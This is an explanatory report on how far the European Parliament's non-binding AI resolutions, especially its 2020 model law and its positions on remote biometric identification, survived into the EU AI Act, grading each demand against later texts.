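# Do early non-binding parliamentary positions on AI survive into binding law?

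## What is a non-binding position, and how can it become law?

A non-binding resolution is a text in which a parliament states a position or makes a request without creating a legal duty. Parliaments sometimes adopt such texts years before anyone drafts a law. In February 2017, the European Parliament, the directly elected assembly of the European Union (EU), asked for EU rules on robots, and more resolutions on artificial intelligence (AI) followed. In 2024, the EU adopted a binding law, the AI Act, which prohibits some uses of AI and attaches duties to others. The Act includes some of what Parliament had asked for, some of it in a weaker form, and omits the rest.

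A single resolution can contain dozens of demands, and some may become law while others fail. Tracing each demand from text to text is therefore more useful than asking whether the whole resolution became law. This takes some knowledge of how the EU makes law, because its procedure differs from most national ones at the first step.

### Why Parliament has to ask

The European Parliament mostly lacks the right to initiate legislation. Every national parliament in the EU except Malta's has this right, according to *The European Parliament as legislator* (Ridley, 2021). Under Article 17(2) of the Treaty on European Union (*Provisions on the Institutions*), the EU can pass a legislative act only on a proposal from the European Commission, its executive body, unless the Treaties provide otherwise. The exceptions are narrow. Parliament may propose the rules for its own election, for instance, but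 even then the governments must approve them unanimously.

*The EU agenda and the right of initiative* (Best, 2021) gives two reasons for this near-monopoly: an independent body would look after the general interest, and it would offset the differences in size between member countries. Many Members of the European Parliament dislike having no general right to propose laws. They expressed their regret in *Parliament’s right of initiative* (2022), also a non-binding resolution, which passed by 420 votes to 117.

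Parliament can make requests, usually in an own-initiative report (INI) on a subject it chooses. A committee drafts the report, and the plenary (the full assembly) passes it by a majority of the votes cast. An INI tends to mix findings, opinions and requests, and the requests may be addressed to the Commission, national governments or anyone else.

The sole purpose of a legislative-initiative report (INL) is to ask the Commission formally for a law, sometimes with a complete draft attached. It is based on Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) (EUR-Lex, *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*, 2016) and needs a majority of all Members, present or not. In a Parliament of 705 seats, its size for most of the AI Act's passage, that means 353 votes in favour, so being absent or abstaining has the same effect as voting against.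 This is partly why INLs are rare. Ridley reports 19 for the 2009–2014 term, compared with 572 INIs.

The high voting threshold can weaken a demand before it reaches the Commission. Ridley follows an INL on the "right to disconnect", a worker's right to ignore work messages outside working hours. Its supporters needed votes from opponents, so they accepted an amendment about respecting an agreement that employers and unions were still putting into practice. In its reply, the Commission focused on that amendment and left the matter to employers and unions.

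The Commission must respond to either an INI or an INL within three months. After an INI, it must tell Parliament in writing what it has done about each specific request, including those it has declined. After an INL, it must reply and then propose a law within a year, include one in its work programme for the following year, or explain in detail why it will do neither. These terms come from a 2010 agreement between the two institutions, which was in force when Parliament adopted its main AI resolutions. The successor agreement, whose text is in the European Parliament's *Report on the revision of the Framework Agreement* (2026), keeps these terms and expressly covers requests to amend or repeal existing laws.

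None of this obliges the Commission to propose anything. Article 225 requires only that it give reasons for declining. Ursula von der Leyen, Commission President since 2019, went further and promised to answer INLs with a legislative act. But European Sources Online's *Parliament’s right of legislative initiative* notes that this promise is subject to proportionality, subsidiarity (the EU acts only where member states cannot do the job well enough alone) and "better law-making", which leave plenty of room to refuse. Deadlines are also often missed. A study that Ridley cites found that the Commission met the three-month limit for only 11% of Parliament's specific legislative requests between January 2017 and May 2019.

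### The resolutions and the AI Act in order

The main AI resolutions and the stages of the AI Act overlap in time, so it helps to have them in one list.

| Date | Event | Kind of text |
|---|---|---|
| 16 February 2017 | Parliament asks for civil law rules on robotics | Resolution (INL) |
| 20 October 2020 | Parliament sends the Commission draft laws on AI ethics and on liability | Resolutions (INL) |
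| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the AI Act | Legislative proposal |
| 6 October 2021 | Parliament states its position on AI in policing and criminal justice | Resolution (INI) |
| 3 May 2022 | Parliament sets out a broad AI strategy, "AI in a digital age" | Resolution (INI) |
| 6 December 2022 | Council agrees its general approach | Mandate for talks |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its negotiating position | Mandate for talks |
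| 9 December 2023 | Negotiators reach a provisional deal | Political agreement |
| 13 March 2024 | Parliament approves the agreed text | Formal first-reading position |
| 21 May 2024 | Council approves the same text | Final adoption |
| 1 August 2024 | AI Act enters into force | Binding law |
| 29 June 2026 | Council gives final approval to the Digital Omnibus | Binding amendment |

*EP Resolution on AI in Criminal Law and Policing* (Pingen, 2021) reports that in October 2021 Parliament called, by 377 votes to 248, for a permanent prohibition on automated recognition of human features in public places, among other things. The Commission's proposal was already more than five months old, so the resolution could influence only what came later: the Council's position, Parliament's own amendments and the talks between them. The same is true of the May 2022 resolution. Members may have pressed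 the same views on the Commission before they voted, but any influence would then have come from those contacts, not from the resolution.

### From proposal to regulation

A Commission proposal starts a legislative procedure, which no resolution can do. Parliament and the Council of the EU, which is made up of ministers from the member states, each work out their own amendments and must then agree on an identical text. For the AI Act, the Council adopted its general approach first, and did so unanimously. Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees backed a draft position in May 2023 by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*. The plenary adopted the position a month later by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's summary of the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

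Parliament, Council and Commission then negotiate in closed meetings called trilogues. Trilogues do not appear in the Treaties, but most EU laws take their final shape in them. *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025) counts 973 trilogues in the 2019–2024 term. The negotiators work from a table with four columns, one for each institution's text and one for the compromise.

The first AI Act trilogue took place on 14 June 2023, right after Parliament's vote. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note from the government then chairing the Council, outlines the talks that followed. The negotiators settled some easier parts in July. In early October they tried and failed to agree on which systems count as high-risk, meaning permitted but subject to duties such as documentation and human oversight. A few days before that attempt,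 the member states' ambassadors had given the Council's negotiators a revised mandate, so the Council, too, can change its position after adopting a general approach. The negotiators reached a deal in December after three days of talks.

Parliament and the Council then each had to approve the deal. Under Rule 59 of Parliament's rules of procedure, as published by the European Parliament (2021), Members normally vote once on the whole text of such a deal. They can decide to vote on amendments instead, but Del Monte points out that any change would reopen negotiations with the Council. A Member who disliked how the deal treated one demand therefore had no easy way to vote against that part alone. The AI Act passed by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*.

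The AI Act is a regulation, a type of EU law that applies directly in every member state without separate national legislation. National governments must still appoint the authorities that supervise the market, set penalties and create "regulatory sandboxes", which are supervised environments for testing AI systems. The EU can also amend the Act. The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 amendment, moved the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and for those built into products to 2 August 2028, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The amendment also prohibited AI practices that generate non-consensual intimate content or child sexual abuse material.

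### Why the June 2023 vote was not another resolution

Press reports often confuse Parliament's negotiating position with its earlier resolutions or with the law itself. A headline such as "Parliament votes to ban facial recognition in public" could have run in October 2021 or June 2023, but neither vote made anything illegal. Parliament's own press release on the May 2023 committee vote said that Members had "endorsed new transparency and risk-management rules for AI systems", when the committees had adopted a draft mandate for talks. Specialists also use the labels loosely. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024) puts "First reading" beside the June 2023 vote, whereas a note by the Council of the EU (2024) dates Parliament's first-reading position to 13 March 2024, after the deal.

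A resolution stands alone, and nobody has to negotiate over it even when Parliament attaches a draft law. The negotiating position, by contrast, consisted of amendments to particular articles of a pending legislative proposal, and the Council could not get its law without Parliament's consent. The minutes of the sitting, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), show that Members first approved the amendments. Dragoş Tudorache, one of the two Members in charge of the file, then asked them to send the matter back to committee for talks with the other institutions. They agreed, and the first reading stayed open.

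The June 2023 text was not law, but it bound Parliament's negotiators politically. They had to start from it, report back to their committees on the talks, and return with a text that a majority would accept. They were free to trade a demand away, but the risk that their colleagues would reject the result held them back.

### Grading what survives

Survival here means what happens to a single demand in a later text, and it has four grades. In an invented example, a parliament resolves that a doctor must check every AI diagnosis before the patient receives it, and some years later a law on AI in hospitals appears.

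| Grade | What the law might contain |
|---|---|
| Kept | A doctor must check every AI diagnosis, in these words or others |
| Narrowed | A doctor must check AI diagnoses of cancer, but no others |
| Replaced by a weaker duty | The hospital must tell patients that it used AI, and no doctor has to check |
| Dropped | Nothing on the subject |

A demand is "narrowed" if the law still requires someone to do what the parliament asked for, and "replaced" if it doesn't. If doctors must check even some diagnoses, the demand is narrowed. The category includes both a law that exempts only emergencies and a law that covers only one rare disease, so the grade means little unless the reader also knows what the law leaves out.

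A demand's grade can also change during the legislative process. The Commission might leave the doctor's check out of its proposal, Parliament might restore it in its negotiating position, and the trilogue might then limit it to cancer. Later delay or repeal needs a separate entry. If legislators kept the full check but later postponed it by two years, the demand still counts as kept, with the delay noted beside it. Otherwise a demand that was adopted and then postponed would look the same as one dropped in the negotiations.

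### What comparing the texts can prove

Comparing the texts shows which came first and how similar they are. The October 2021 resolution could not have influenced the Commission's draft, because the draft came first. But even when a similar text came earlier, that doesn't prove it influenced the later one. On 1 and 2 October 2020, the European Council, made up of the EU's heads of state or government, invited the Commission to clearly define high-risk AI systems. Parliament sent its draft laws less than three weeks later. If the Commission's proposal resembles Parliament's draft on that point, either request might explain the resemblance, or the Commission may have already been planning to take that approach.

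Comparing texts can also miss influence. In its general approach, the Council wanted to let companies test high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions for up to 12 months. In the compromise column of the October 2023 note, the limit is six months, with a possible extension of six more. Parliament's column is empty at that point, and the columns don't explain the change. In the covering pages, however, the Council's chair describes the added safeguards as necessary for a deal with Parliament. Parliament had influenced a clause for which its mandate contained no wording, so matching phrases would not have revealed that influence.

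The right to disconnect is a similar case outside AI. Parliament requested a law, but the Commission had not proposed one by the end of 2021, when Ridley was writing. A comparison of EU texts at that point would have counted the demand as dropped, even though several member states were working on national laws that, according to Ridley, were inspired by Parliament's request.

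## How much of Parliament's 2020 model law did the Commission take up?

On 20 October 2020, Parliament asked the Commission for a law on the ethics of AI and attached a complete draft regulation with 24 articles and an annex. Ibán García del Blanco, a Spanish Socialist, was the rapporteur, the Member who steers a file through Parliament. Six months later, the Commission published its own proposal, which became the AI Act. Both texts are drafted as laws, so a reader can compare them article by article. They share a general design, but the Commission left out or weakened most of what only Parliament had asked for. Some of it came back in 2023, when Parliament could amend the proposal.

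### Parliament's draft

The draft law appears in the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020), the committee version of the resolution. The draft defines AI as a system, in software or hardware, that displays intelligent behaviour by interpreting its environment and acting with some autonomy to reach specific goals. Members adapted this definition from a 2018 Commission communication, according to a footnote in the final resolution (European Parliament, 2020).

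The model law required all AI to comply with EU law and respect human dignity, autonomy, safety and other fundamental rights, but its heavier duties applied only to high-risk technologies. An annex listed eight sectors, such as education, healthcare and finance, and fourteen uses, such as recruitment, grading students and granting loans. Parliament called the list "exhaustive and cumulative", meaning that nothing outside it could count as high-risk and that a system had to be in a listed sector and have a listed use. Software that decides on bank loans would meet both conditions, while software that schedules hospital appointments would meet only the first, because scheduling is not a listed use.

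Even then, a national supervisory authority had to assess how likely and how severe the harm might be before a system counted as high-risk. The Commission would keep a common EU list of the technologies that authorities had identified as high-risk.

High-risk technologies had to meet a long series of conditions:

- Humans had to have full oversight of them and be able to halt them.
- They had to be secure, accurate, easy to explain and well documented, and users had to know that they were dealing with AI.
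- They had to be unbiased, stay out of elections, spread no disinformation and not widen the gender gap.
- The authorities had to assess their environmental sustainability.

Article 12 of Parliament's model law allowed only public authorities to use remote biometric identification (RBI), and only under certain conditions. A recital asked public bodies to assess effects on fundamental rights before using high-risk systems.

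The national authority would check each high-risk technology against these duties and, if it passed, issue a "European certificate of ethical compliance". Developers of other AI could apply for the certificate voluntarily. In the resolution itself, Members suggested that public bodies might be allowed to buy high-risk AI only if it had a certificate. The draft also gave people a right to seek redress for harm and extended the EU's whistleblower protection to anyone who reported a breach.

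Parliament's draft lacked two features that readers now associate with the AI Act, a list of prohibited AI practices and fines. It left member states to take "all measures necessary" to enforce its rules. The Commission's proposal was stricter on both points.

### What the White Paper already contained

The Commission had published a White Paper on AI, a discussion document that often precedes a proposal, on 19 February 2020, eight months before Parliament voted. The White Paper already outlined a risk-based law with the same two tests, a listed sector and a risky use, both of which had to be met. The hospital scheduling example also comes from it. Parliament's annex describes the public sector in almost the same words as a White Paper footnote that mentions asylum, migration, border controls, the judiciary and social security.

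The duties also overlap. The White Paper's options for human oversight included the "ability to intervene in real time and deactivate" a system, according to a summary on Mondaq, a legal commentary website. The Commission was also considering a compulsory check, or conformity assessment, before high-risk AI reached the market. For other AI, it was considering a voluntary label that would let companies advertise their products as "trustworthy", according to *AI outlook Europe initiates AI regulation introducing the principle of trustworthy AI* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2020). This label looks much like the voluntary half of Parliament's certificate.

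Parliament wrote a finished legal text, whereas the White Paper had offered options. Parliament's text added an official certificate for every high-risk technology, an environmental assessment, a duty concerning the gender gap and a whistleblower clause. It also named sectors that the White Paper had not given as examples, including education, finance and defence.

The Commission already planned to legislate on AI before Parliament voted, so Parliament could hope to influence only the content of the law. In 2019, before she took office, von der Leyen had promised a law on the human and ethical implications of AI. On the eve of the vote, Agence Europe's *Parliament supports a mandatory liability regime for high-risk artificial intelligence systems* reported that the Commission's work programme called for AI legislation covering safety, liability, fundamental rights and data.

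### How the Commission replied

In the explanatory memorandum to its *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), the Commission noted that Parliament had attached a legislative text to its resolution and recalled von der Leyen's promise to respond to such requests. It said the proposal "takes into account" the resolution, subject to the same reservations as that promise. The passage does not go through Parliament's articles or explain why the Commission accepted some and left out others. In the memorandum, the Commission also credited the European Council and a public consultation that drew 1,215 contributions and more than 450 position papers.

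Recital 8 of the AI Act states that the Act protects ethical principles "as specifically requested by the European Parliament", and a footnote cites the October 2020 resolution. The Commission had used the same phrase in recital 5 of its proposal. Recitals explain a law and create no duties, so the citation shows that the drafters knew the resolution and wanted to be seen answering it, but not which articles, if any, they changed because of it.

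Parliament adopted the resolution before the Commission made its proposal, but the resolution was published after it. The resolution appeared in the EU's Official Journal only on 6 October 2021, as the law firm Stibbe's *Law and AI (part 2)* notes, a year after Parliament had adopted it.

The proposal sorted AI into four groups. It banned a few practices, imposed detailed duties on high-risk systems, and imposed lighter transparency duties on some others, such as chatbots and deepfakes. Everything else had no new duties, though companies could sign voluntary codes of conduct. National authorities would enforce the rules, with fines of up to €30 million or 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. The final Act raised the maximum to €35 million or 7%.

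### The demands one by one

The table grades Parliament's main demands twice, once against the Commission's proposal and once against the Act as adopted in 2024.

| Demand in Parliament's draft | Commission proposal, 2021 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for a fixed list of high-risk uses (Articles 6 and 14, annex) | Narrowed: no military or election uses, among others | Narrowed: election uses added, some lower-risk systems exempt |
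| Full human oversight at any time (Article 7) | Narrowed | Narrowed |
| Power to regain control, including by halting the system (Article 7) | Kept | Kept |
| Security, accuracy and documentation (Article 8) | Kept | Kept |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI (Article 8) | Kept | Kept |
| Unbiased systems (Article 9) | Replaced: providers examine their data for bias | Replaced: providers must also act on the bias they find |
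| No widening of the gender gap (Article 10) | Dropped | Replaced: voluntary codes |
| Official environmental assessment (Article 11) | Replaced: voluntary codes | Replaced: voluntary codes and technical standards |
| Redress for harm (Article 13) | Dropped | Replaced: right to complain to an authority |
| Official compliance check and ethics certificate (Articles 15 and 16) | Replaced: mostly self-assessment | Replaced: mostly self-assessment |
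| Independent national authorities (Article 18) | Narrowed: impartial, but not expressly independent | Kept |
| Whistleblower protection (Article 19) | Dropped | Kept |
| Coordination at EU level (Article 20) | Kept: AI Board | Kept: AI Board and AI Office |

Some of these grades are generous. A voluntary code counts as "replaced" only because public bodies must encourage companies to draw one up, though no company has to sign it. Some provisions graded "kept" also lost detail. Parliament wanted high-risk systems to be "easily explainable" and all their operations reproducible, while the Act requires enough transparency for deployers to interpret the output and use it properly.

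The demands that the Commission kept in 2021 were ones it had already floated in its White Paper, while those it dropped or replaced were mostly Parliament's additions. The main exceptions are two high-risk uses, student assessment and credit scoring, which appeared in Parliament's annex and the Commission's list but not among the White Paper's examples. Those examples were only illustrative, so the Commission may have been planning to add both uses anyway.

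The two lists differ, although both use the label "high-risk". The Commission replaced the test of sector plus use with a list of specific uses, and added AI that serves as a safety component in products such as machinery, toys and medical devices. The listed uses included recruitment, public benefits, road traffic and energy supply. The Commission excluded military AI from the law. Self-driving cars also fell outside its direct scope, but the Commission explained that the EU would take the law's requirements into account when writing future vehicle rules. Waste management and emissions control, both in Parliament's annex, did not become high-risk categories of their own.

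### Human oversight, word by word

Article 7 of Parliament's draft required high-risk technologies to work "in a manner that guarantees full human oversight at any time". They also had to allow "full human control to be regained when needed", including by altering or halting them.

Parliament had already softened the second part before it voted. The rapporteur's draft from spring 2020, quoted in Statewatch's *Draft report with recommendations to the Commission*, required AI to "allow the retrieval of human control at any time". Andrzej Halicki, a Polish Member, proposed changing "at any time" to "when needed", according to *143 Amendments of Andrzej HALICKI related to 2020/2012(INL)* on Parltrack, a website that follows Parliament's files. The committee's text uses his wording. Starting the comparison with the adopted resolution would miss this change and attribute any later weakening to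 the Commission.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. It omits Parliament's words "guarantees", "full" and "at any time", but is far more precise about what the person overseeing the system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". That person must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of people's tendency to trust machines too much, and ignore or reverse the system's output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it "in a safe state".

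If an employer used software to rank job applicants, Parliament's draft would have required both the developer and the employer to ensure full human oversight at every moment, though it is unclear what that meant in practice. Under the Act, the provider must build in the means of oversight, and the employer must assign someone with the necessary competence, training and authority, but nobody has to review each ranking. The Act therefore narrows the first half of Parliament's demand and keeps the second. However, a provider could cite the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" to argue that its product needs no stop button, so a strict grader might call the second half narrowed as well.

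The stop button probably did not come from Parliament. The White Paper gave the example of a stop button in a driverless car, and Parliament's 2020 draft never mentioned a button. The words "safe state" are more likely to have come from Parliament. They were not in Article 14 of the Commission's proposal, and Parliament added them in its negotiating position of June 2023. Its 2020 draft had contained the same idea, in a recital about "a fail-safe shutdown" and in a duty to make it possible to return a faulty system to an earlier, safe state. The trilogue kept "safe state" but removed Parliament's exception for cases where human interference would increase the risk.

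Article 14 is among the duties that the Digital Omnibus postponed, so it does not yet bind anyone.

### Who checks the system

Parliament and the Commission disagreed most about the certificate. It would have confirmed that a technology complied with Articles 6 to 12 of the draft, much as other certificates confirm compliance with safety rules. Despite its name, it would not have involved a separate moral judgement. Parliament's important choice was to have a public authority do the checking.

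The Commission gave most of the checking to the provider. For most stand-alone high-risk systems, the provider draws up technical documentation, checks its own system against the law, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE marking, which also appears on toys and electrical goods. It then registers the system in an EU database. An outside body takes part only in certain cases, such as some biometric systems and products whose own safety laws already require one. The Commission justified this on the grounds that AI was changing fast and expertise in auditing it was only beginning to accumulate. In its White Paper, the Commission had raised the idea of having independent bodies do the checks, so it moved away from its own earlier thinking as well as Parliament's.

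Parliament was less consistent than its draft suggests. In paragraph 82 of the resolution, it asked for the EU's general product safety framework to apply to AI embedded in products, and the Commission modelled its proposal on that framework. Parliament thus supported an approach that helped to displace the certificate it requested elsewhere in the resolution.

The Commission also left out the voluntary certificate. Parliament and the Commission had both suggested some kind of quality mark for lower-risk AI in 2020, but the Commission's eventual proposal contained only codes of conduct. Early agreement between the two institutions evidently did not guarantee that an idea would survive. Parliament did not revive the certificate in its 2023 negotiating position.

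National authorities survived, but their role changed. Parliament wanted them to assess and approve high-risk technologies. Under the Act, they mainly supervise the market, and they can demand documents, investigate, and order a company to correct or withdraw a system. The Commission's proposal required them to be impartial, and the final text adds that they must act independently.

The rapporteur's explanatory statement still refers to a "European agency" that would supervise the regulation, but for supervision at EU level the articles mention only the Commission and any other bodies the EU might designate. The Commission proposed a board of national representatives. In 2023, Parliament asked for an independent AI Office with its own legal personality, but the current AI Office is part of the Commission.

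### What came back in 2023

Whistleblower protection is the clearest example of a 2020 provision that returned. Article 19 of the 2020 draft was a single sentence applying the EU's whistleblower directive to anyone who reported a breach of the regulation. The Commission's proposal had no such clause. Parliament put the sentence back in June 2023, and it became Article 87 of the Act, with "infringements" in place of "breaches". The sentence is a standard formula, and the EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 contains nearly the same one, so the match doesn't prove that the negotiators copied the 2020 draft. Parliament did ask for the protection twice, and it became law only after the second request, when the Council had to negotiate over it.

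The Act provides a weaker form of redress than Parliament proposed in 2020. Parliament's draft gave people a right to seek redress for harm that high-risk AI had caused in breach of the rules. The Commission's proposal gave affected people no right to complain. In 2023, Parliament asked for rights to complain to the national authority, to take that authority to court, and to receive an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk AI. The Act includes the rights to complain and to receive an explanation, but not the special right to go to court. A complaint may lead to an investigation, but it does not provide compensation to the person who was harmed.

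Parliament's 2020 annex listed "electoral processes and political campaigns" among its high-risk uses. The Commission left them out, Parliament restored them in 2023, and the Act now treats AI intended to influence how people vote as high-risk. This is narrower than the 2020 entry because the Act exempts tools that only help to organise a campaign.

Parliament's proposals on gender equality and the environment were the hardest to get into law. The gender clause was already contentious in 2020, when Parliament voted separately on two parts of Article 10, according to Parltrack. In 2023, Parliament instead added an article of general principles, which asked everyone covered by the law to make their "best efforts" to respect values that included gender equality and environmental well-being. It also wanted high-risk systems to be able to record their energy use. The negotiators removed the article,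 though a recital now refers to similar principles from the Commission's expert group. The Act calls for technical standards on energy consumption and requires providers of general-purpose models to document how much energy their models use. Otherwise, it leaves gender equality and environmental sustainability in high-risk systems to voluntary codes. The official environmental assessment that Parliament drafted in 2020 was never revived.

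## Did the ban on biometric identification in public places survive?

A ban survived, but a much narrower one than Parliament voted for in 2023. The AI Act bars police from using live facial recognition in public places unless they are looking for certain victims or missing people, preventing a serious threat, or seeking a suspect in one of 16 kinds of serious crime. Even then, they need a national law that allows it. The ban does not cover shops and other private users, or police searches of recorded footage, which have separate rules. Parliament asked for something different in 2020, 2021 and 2023, so how much of its position survived also depends on which year's position is compared with the Act.

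The ban concerns remote biometric identification (RBI), which identifies people at a distance by matching their faces or other bodily features against a database. For example, a camera at a station entrance might compare everyone who walks past with photographs of wanted people. EU texts call this "real-time" RBI. When police run the same comparison later on recordings, the texts call it "post" RBI. A passport gate that checks one traveller against one photograph is not RBI.

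### Parliament first asked for limits

In 2020, the European Parliament was willing to let public authorities use remote biometric identification (RBI). Recital 38 of its model law called for any such use to be "disclosed, proportionate, targeted" and restricted in time (European Parliament, 2020). Authorities could use RBI to protect people or deal with national emergencies, but not to protect property, and courts could review the limits. Article 12 reserved RBI for public authorities, so a supermarket could not have used it to spot known shoplifters.

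The Commission had briefly considered a stricter measure, a ban of three to five years on facial recognition in public places. The idea appeared in leaked drafts, according to Science|Business' *EU considers sweeping new AI rules, with fines if companies don’t comply*, but the Commission later abandoned it. Some governments opposed a ban. Christakis and Becuywe (2021), in *Facial Recognition in the Draft European AI Regulation*, report that France, Finland, the Czech Republic and Denmark defended the use of facial recognition for public security, under strict conditions, when the Commission consulted on its White Paper.

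Campaigners wanted a full ban. In early 2021, a coalition of civil society groups called Reclaim Your Face began collecting signatures for a European Citizens' Initiative, a petition that the Commission must answer if a million people sign it. It fell short of that number. On 8 March, 116 Members of Parliament wrote to von der Leyen in support of the campaigners' calls, according to eucrim's *Plans to Regulate AI Technology Enabling Biometric Mass Surveillance under Fire*. They were more cautious than the campaign, mentioning only "the possibility to ban or prohibit" AI that is incompatible with fundamental rights. Von der Leyen answered on 29 March that such AI would face stronger measures than the mandatory rules for high-risk systems, according to *Civil society calls for stronger protections for fundamental rights* (2021) by European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights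 groups.

### The leaked draft and the published one

A draft of the Commission's proposal leaked in mid-April. According to Science|Business, it prohibited indiscriminate surveillance but let public authorities carry it out "for the purpose of safeguarding public security". It also required prior authorisation for remote biometric identification, according to EPIC's *Draft EU AI Regulation Would Ban Social Scoring, Limit 'High-Risk' Uses* (2021).

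Two days after the leak, 40 Members wrote to the Commission, with Patrick Breyer of the German Pirate Party as first signatory. They objected to the exemption for public security, the usual reason governments give for mass surveillance. They pointed out that a ban on surveillance of "all natural persons" might never apply, because no system could watch everyone on Earth. They also warned that the authorisation clauses could become a new legal basis for biometric surveillance that existing data protection law did not allow. Campaigners later made the same objection to the Act itself.

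The Commission published its proposal on 21 April, six days after the letter. It had dropped the general clause on indiscriminate surveillance, as GRC World Forums noted. It had also added a ban on live RBI by police in publicly accessible spaces, unless this was "strictly necessary" for one of three purposes.

The Members' letter may not have caused the change, despite the timing. According to EDRi, the leaked draft dated from January, so the Commission could have rewritten it weeks before the letter arrived. The March letter had more time to influence the text, but it did not ask for this clause.

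Von der Leyen (2021) replied to Breyer on 10 May that the leaked draft did not reflect the Commission's final position. She agreed that unconditional use of remote biometric identification could make people feel constantly watched and deter them from assembling freely. But she defended "a few, narrowly defined exceptions", because the technology could help find missing children or stop an imminent terrorist attack.

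### Three exceptions and several gaps

Under the proposal, police could use live RBI for any of these purposes:

- to search for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children;
- to prevent a "specific, substantial and imminent threat" to life or physical safety, or a terrorist attack;
- to find, identify or prosecute someone suspected of one of 32 offences listed in the law on the European Arrest Warrant, if the offence carried a maximum sentence of at least three years.

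The purposes could be interpreted broadly. In slides for an expert group, the European Commission explained that the "imminent threat" might be to a vulnerable missing person who urgently needed medication.

Police would need authorisation from a judge or an independent administrative authority for each use. They would also need a national law, because each country could choose to adopt all, some or none of the exceptions. Christakis and Becuywe describe this as an attempt to "nationalise" the argument over a ban. At a workshop they organised, whose participants included Commission officials, speakers attributed the choice to the limits of EU powers. National governments are responsible for national security and identity checks, and mostly for public order.

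The prohibition did not cover many uses. A private stadium could still scan the crowd for fans it had banned, and a city council could use live RBI for purposes other than policing, though data protection law would still apply to both. Police could also search recordings. Christakis and Becuywe cite a 2019 case in which police used facial recognition to identify a man after a burglary in Lyon. He challenged the method in court and lost. All RBI systems would count as high-risk, so their makers would have to meet requirements on accuracy, data quality and human oversight before selling them.

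Critics disputed from the start whether this was a ban. Ni Loideain (2021) headed her discussion of the clause "No ban on law enforcement use of live facial recognition". In June 2021, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion on the proposal. They called for a general ban on automated recognition of human features, such as faces, gait, fingerprints, DNA, voice and keystrokes, in publicly accessible spaces "in any context". Such a ban would have covered the stadium as well as the police. The opinion was advisory, like Parliament's resolutions.

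### What the October 2021 resolution asked for

News reports often described Parliament's resolution of October 2021 as a call to ban facial recognition in public places. The text, the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police* (2021), contains three separate demands:

- **Paragraph 26** calls for a permanent prohibition on automated recognition of "other human features" in public places, and gives gait, fingerprints, DNA and voice as examples.
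- **Paragraph 27** calls for a moratorium on police use of facial recognition to identify people, unless it serves strictly to identify victims of crime.
- **Paragraph 31** calls for a ban on biometric processing by police "that leads to mass surveillance in publicly accessible spaces".

In paragraph 26, "other human features" means features other than the face, because the paragraph before it deals with facial recognition. The list of examples closely resembles the one in the data protection authorities' opinion, but leaves out faces. Parliament therefore wanted a permanent ban on cameras that recognise people by their walk, but only a temporary ban on those that recognise people by their faces.

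The moratorium would have lasted until technical standards complied fully with fundamental rights, results were unbiased, the law provided strict safeguards and democratic control, and there was evidence that the technology was necessary and proportionate. Parliament did not specify who would decide when these conditions were met. While in force, the moratorium would have been broader than the Commission's ban, because it was not limited to live use or to public places, and it would have stopped the French police from identifying the man in Lyon.

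Paragraph 31 is harder to interpret. A system that scans every passenger to find one of them could count as mass surveillance, and campaigners would say it does. A police force could answer that it was searching for one person and ignoring the rest. If the campaigners are right, paragraph 31 already prohibits most live facial recognition by police in public places, and the moratorium adds little there. Since Parliament included both, some Members probably understood mass surveillance more narrowly. The wording allowed Members to vote for the same text even if they disagreed about what counts as mass surveillance.

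### The Council and Parliament move apart

In its general approach of December 2022, the Council widened the exceptions to the ban. According to the Council of the EU, threats no longer had to be "imminent" to justify live RBI, and threats to health and critical infrastructure now counted. Governments could also add crimes to the list of 32 if they carried a maximum sentence of at least five years. According to heise online's *AI Regulation*, the Council also wanted to let authorities use the technology on people who refused to identify themselves during an identity check. It excluded prisons and border control areas from its definition of public spaces.

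CDT Europe, the Brussels office of a digital rights organisation, concluded that the Council had weakened the prohibition. AlgorithmWatch went further in *How the German government decided not to protect people*, arguing that the text now enabled remote biometric identification more than it prohibited it. Germany's vote also bears on how much non-binding positions are worth, because its governing parties had written in their coalition agreement that EU law must rule out biometric identification in public spaces. The Council's vote was unanimous, so Germany supported a text that did not rule it out.

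In June 2023, Parliament instead removed all three exceptions from the ban on live remote biometric identification (RBI) and extended the ban to every user and purpose, after rejecting amendments on RBI from the centre-right European People's Party, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position and confirm ban*. Pingen's (2023) *EP's Amendments to the AI Act* reports that Parliament also prohibited RBI on recorded footage, except where police were prosecuting a serious crime and had a judge's authorisation. This was the first time Parliament had adopted the simple ban on live facial recognition that many people thought it had requested in 2021. EDRi called it a historic step in *EU Parliament calls for ban of public facial recognition*.

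### The bargain of late 2023

The two positions on live RBI left little room for a compromise that both sides could call their own. In October 2023, Spain, then chairing the Council, suggested one in a note to the other governments. Parliament would accept exceptions to the live ban, but narrower ones than the Commission had proposed. Police could search only for victims of abduction, trafficking and sexual exploitation, and the list of crimes would shrink from 32 to 16. Parliament would also give up some of the other prohibitions it had added, and those uses would be classed as high-risk instead.

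The note also listed possible safeguards. Only a judge would be able to authorise live use. Governments might have to report regularly, perhaps twice a year, on how long the systems ran, how many people were on the watch lists and how often the systems made mistakes.

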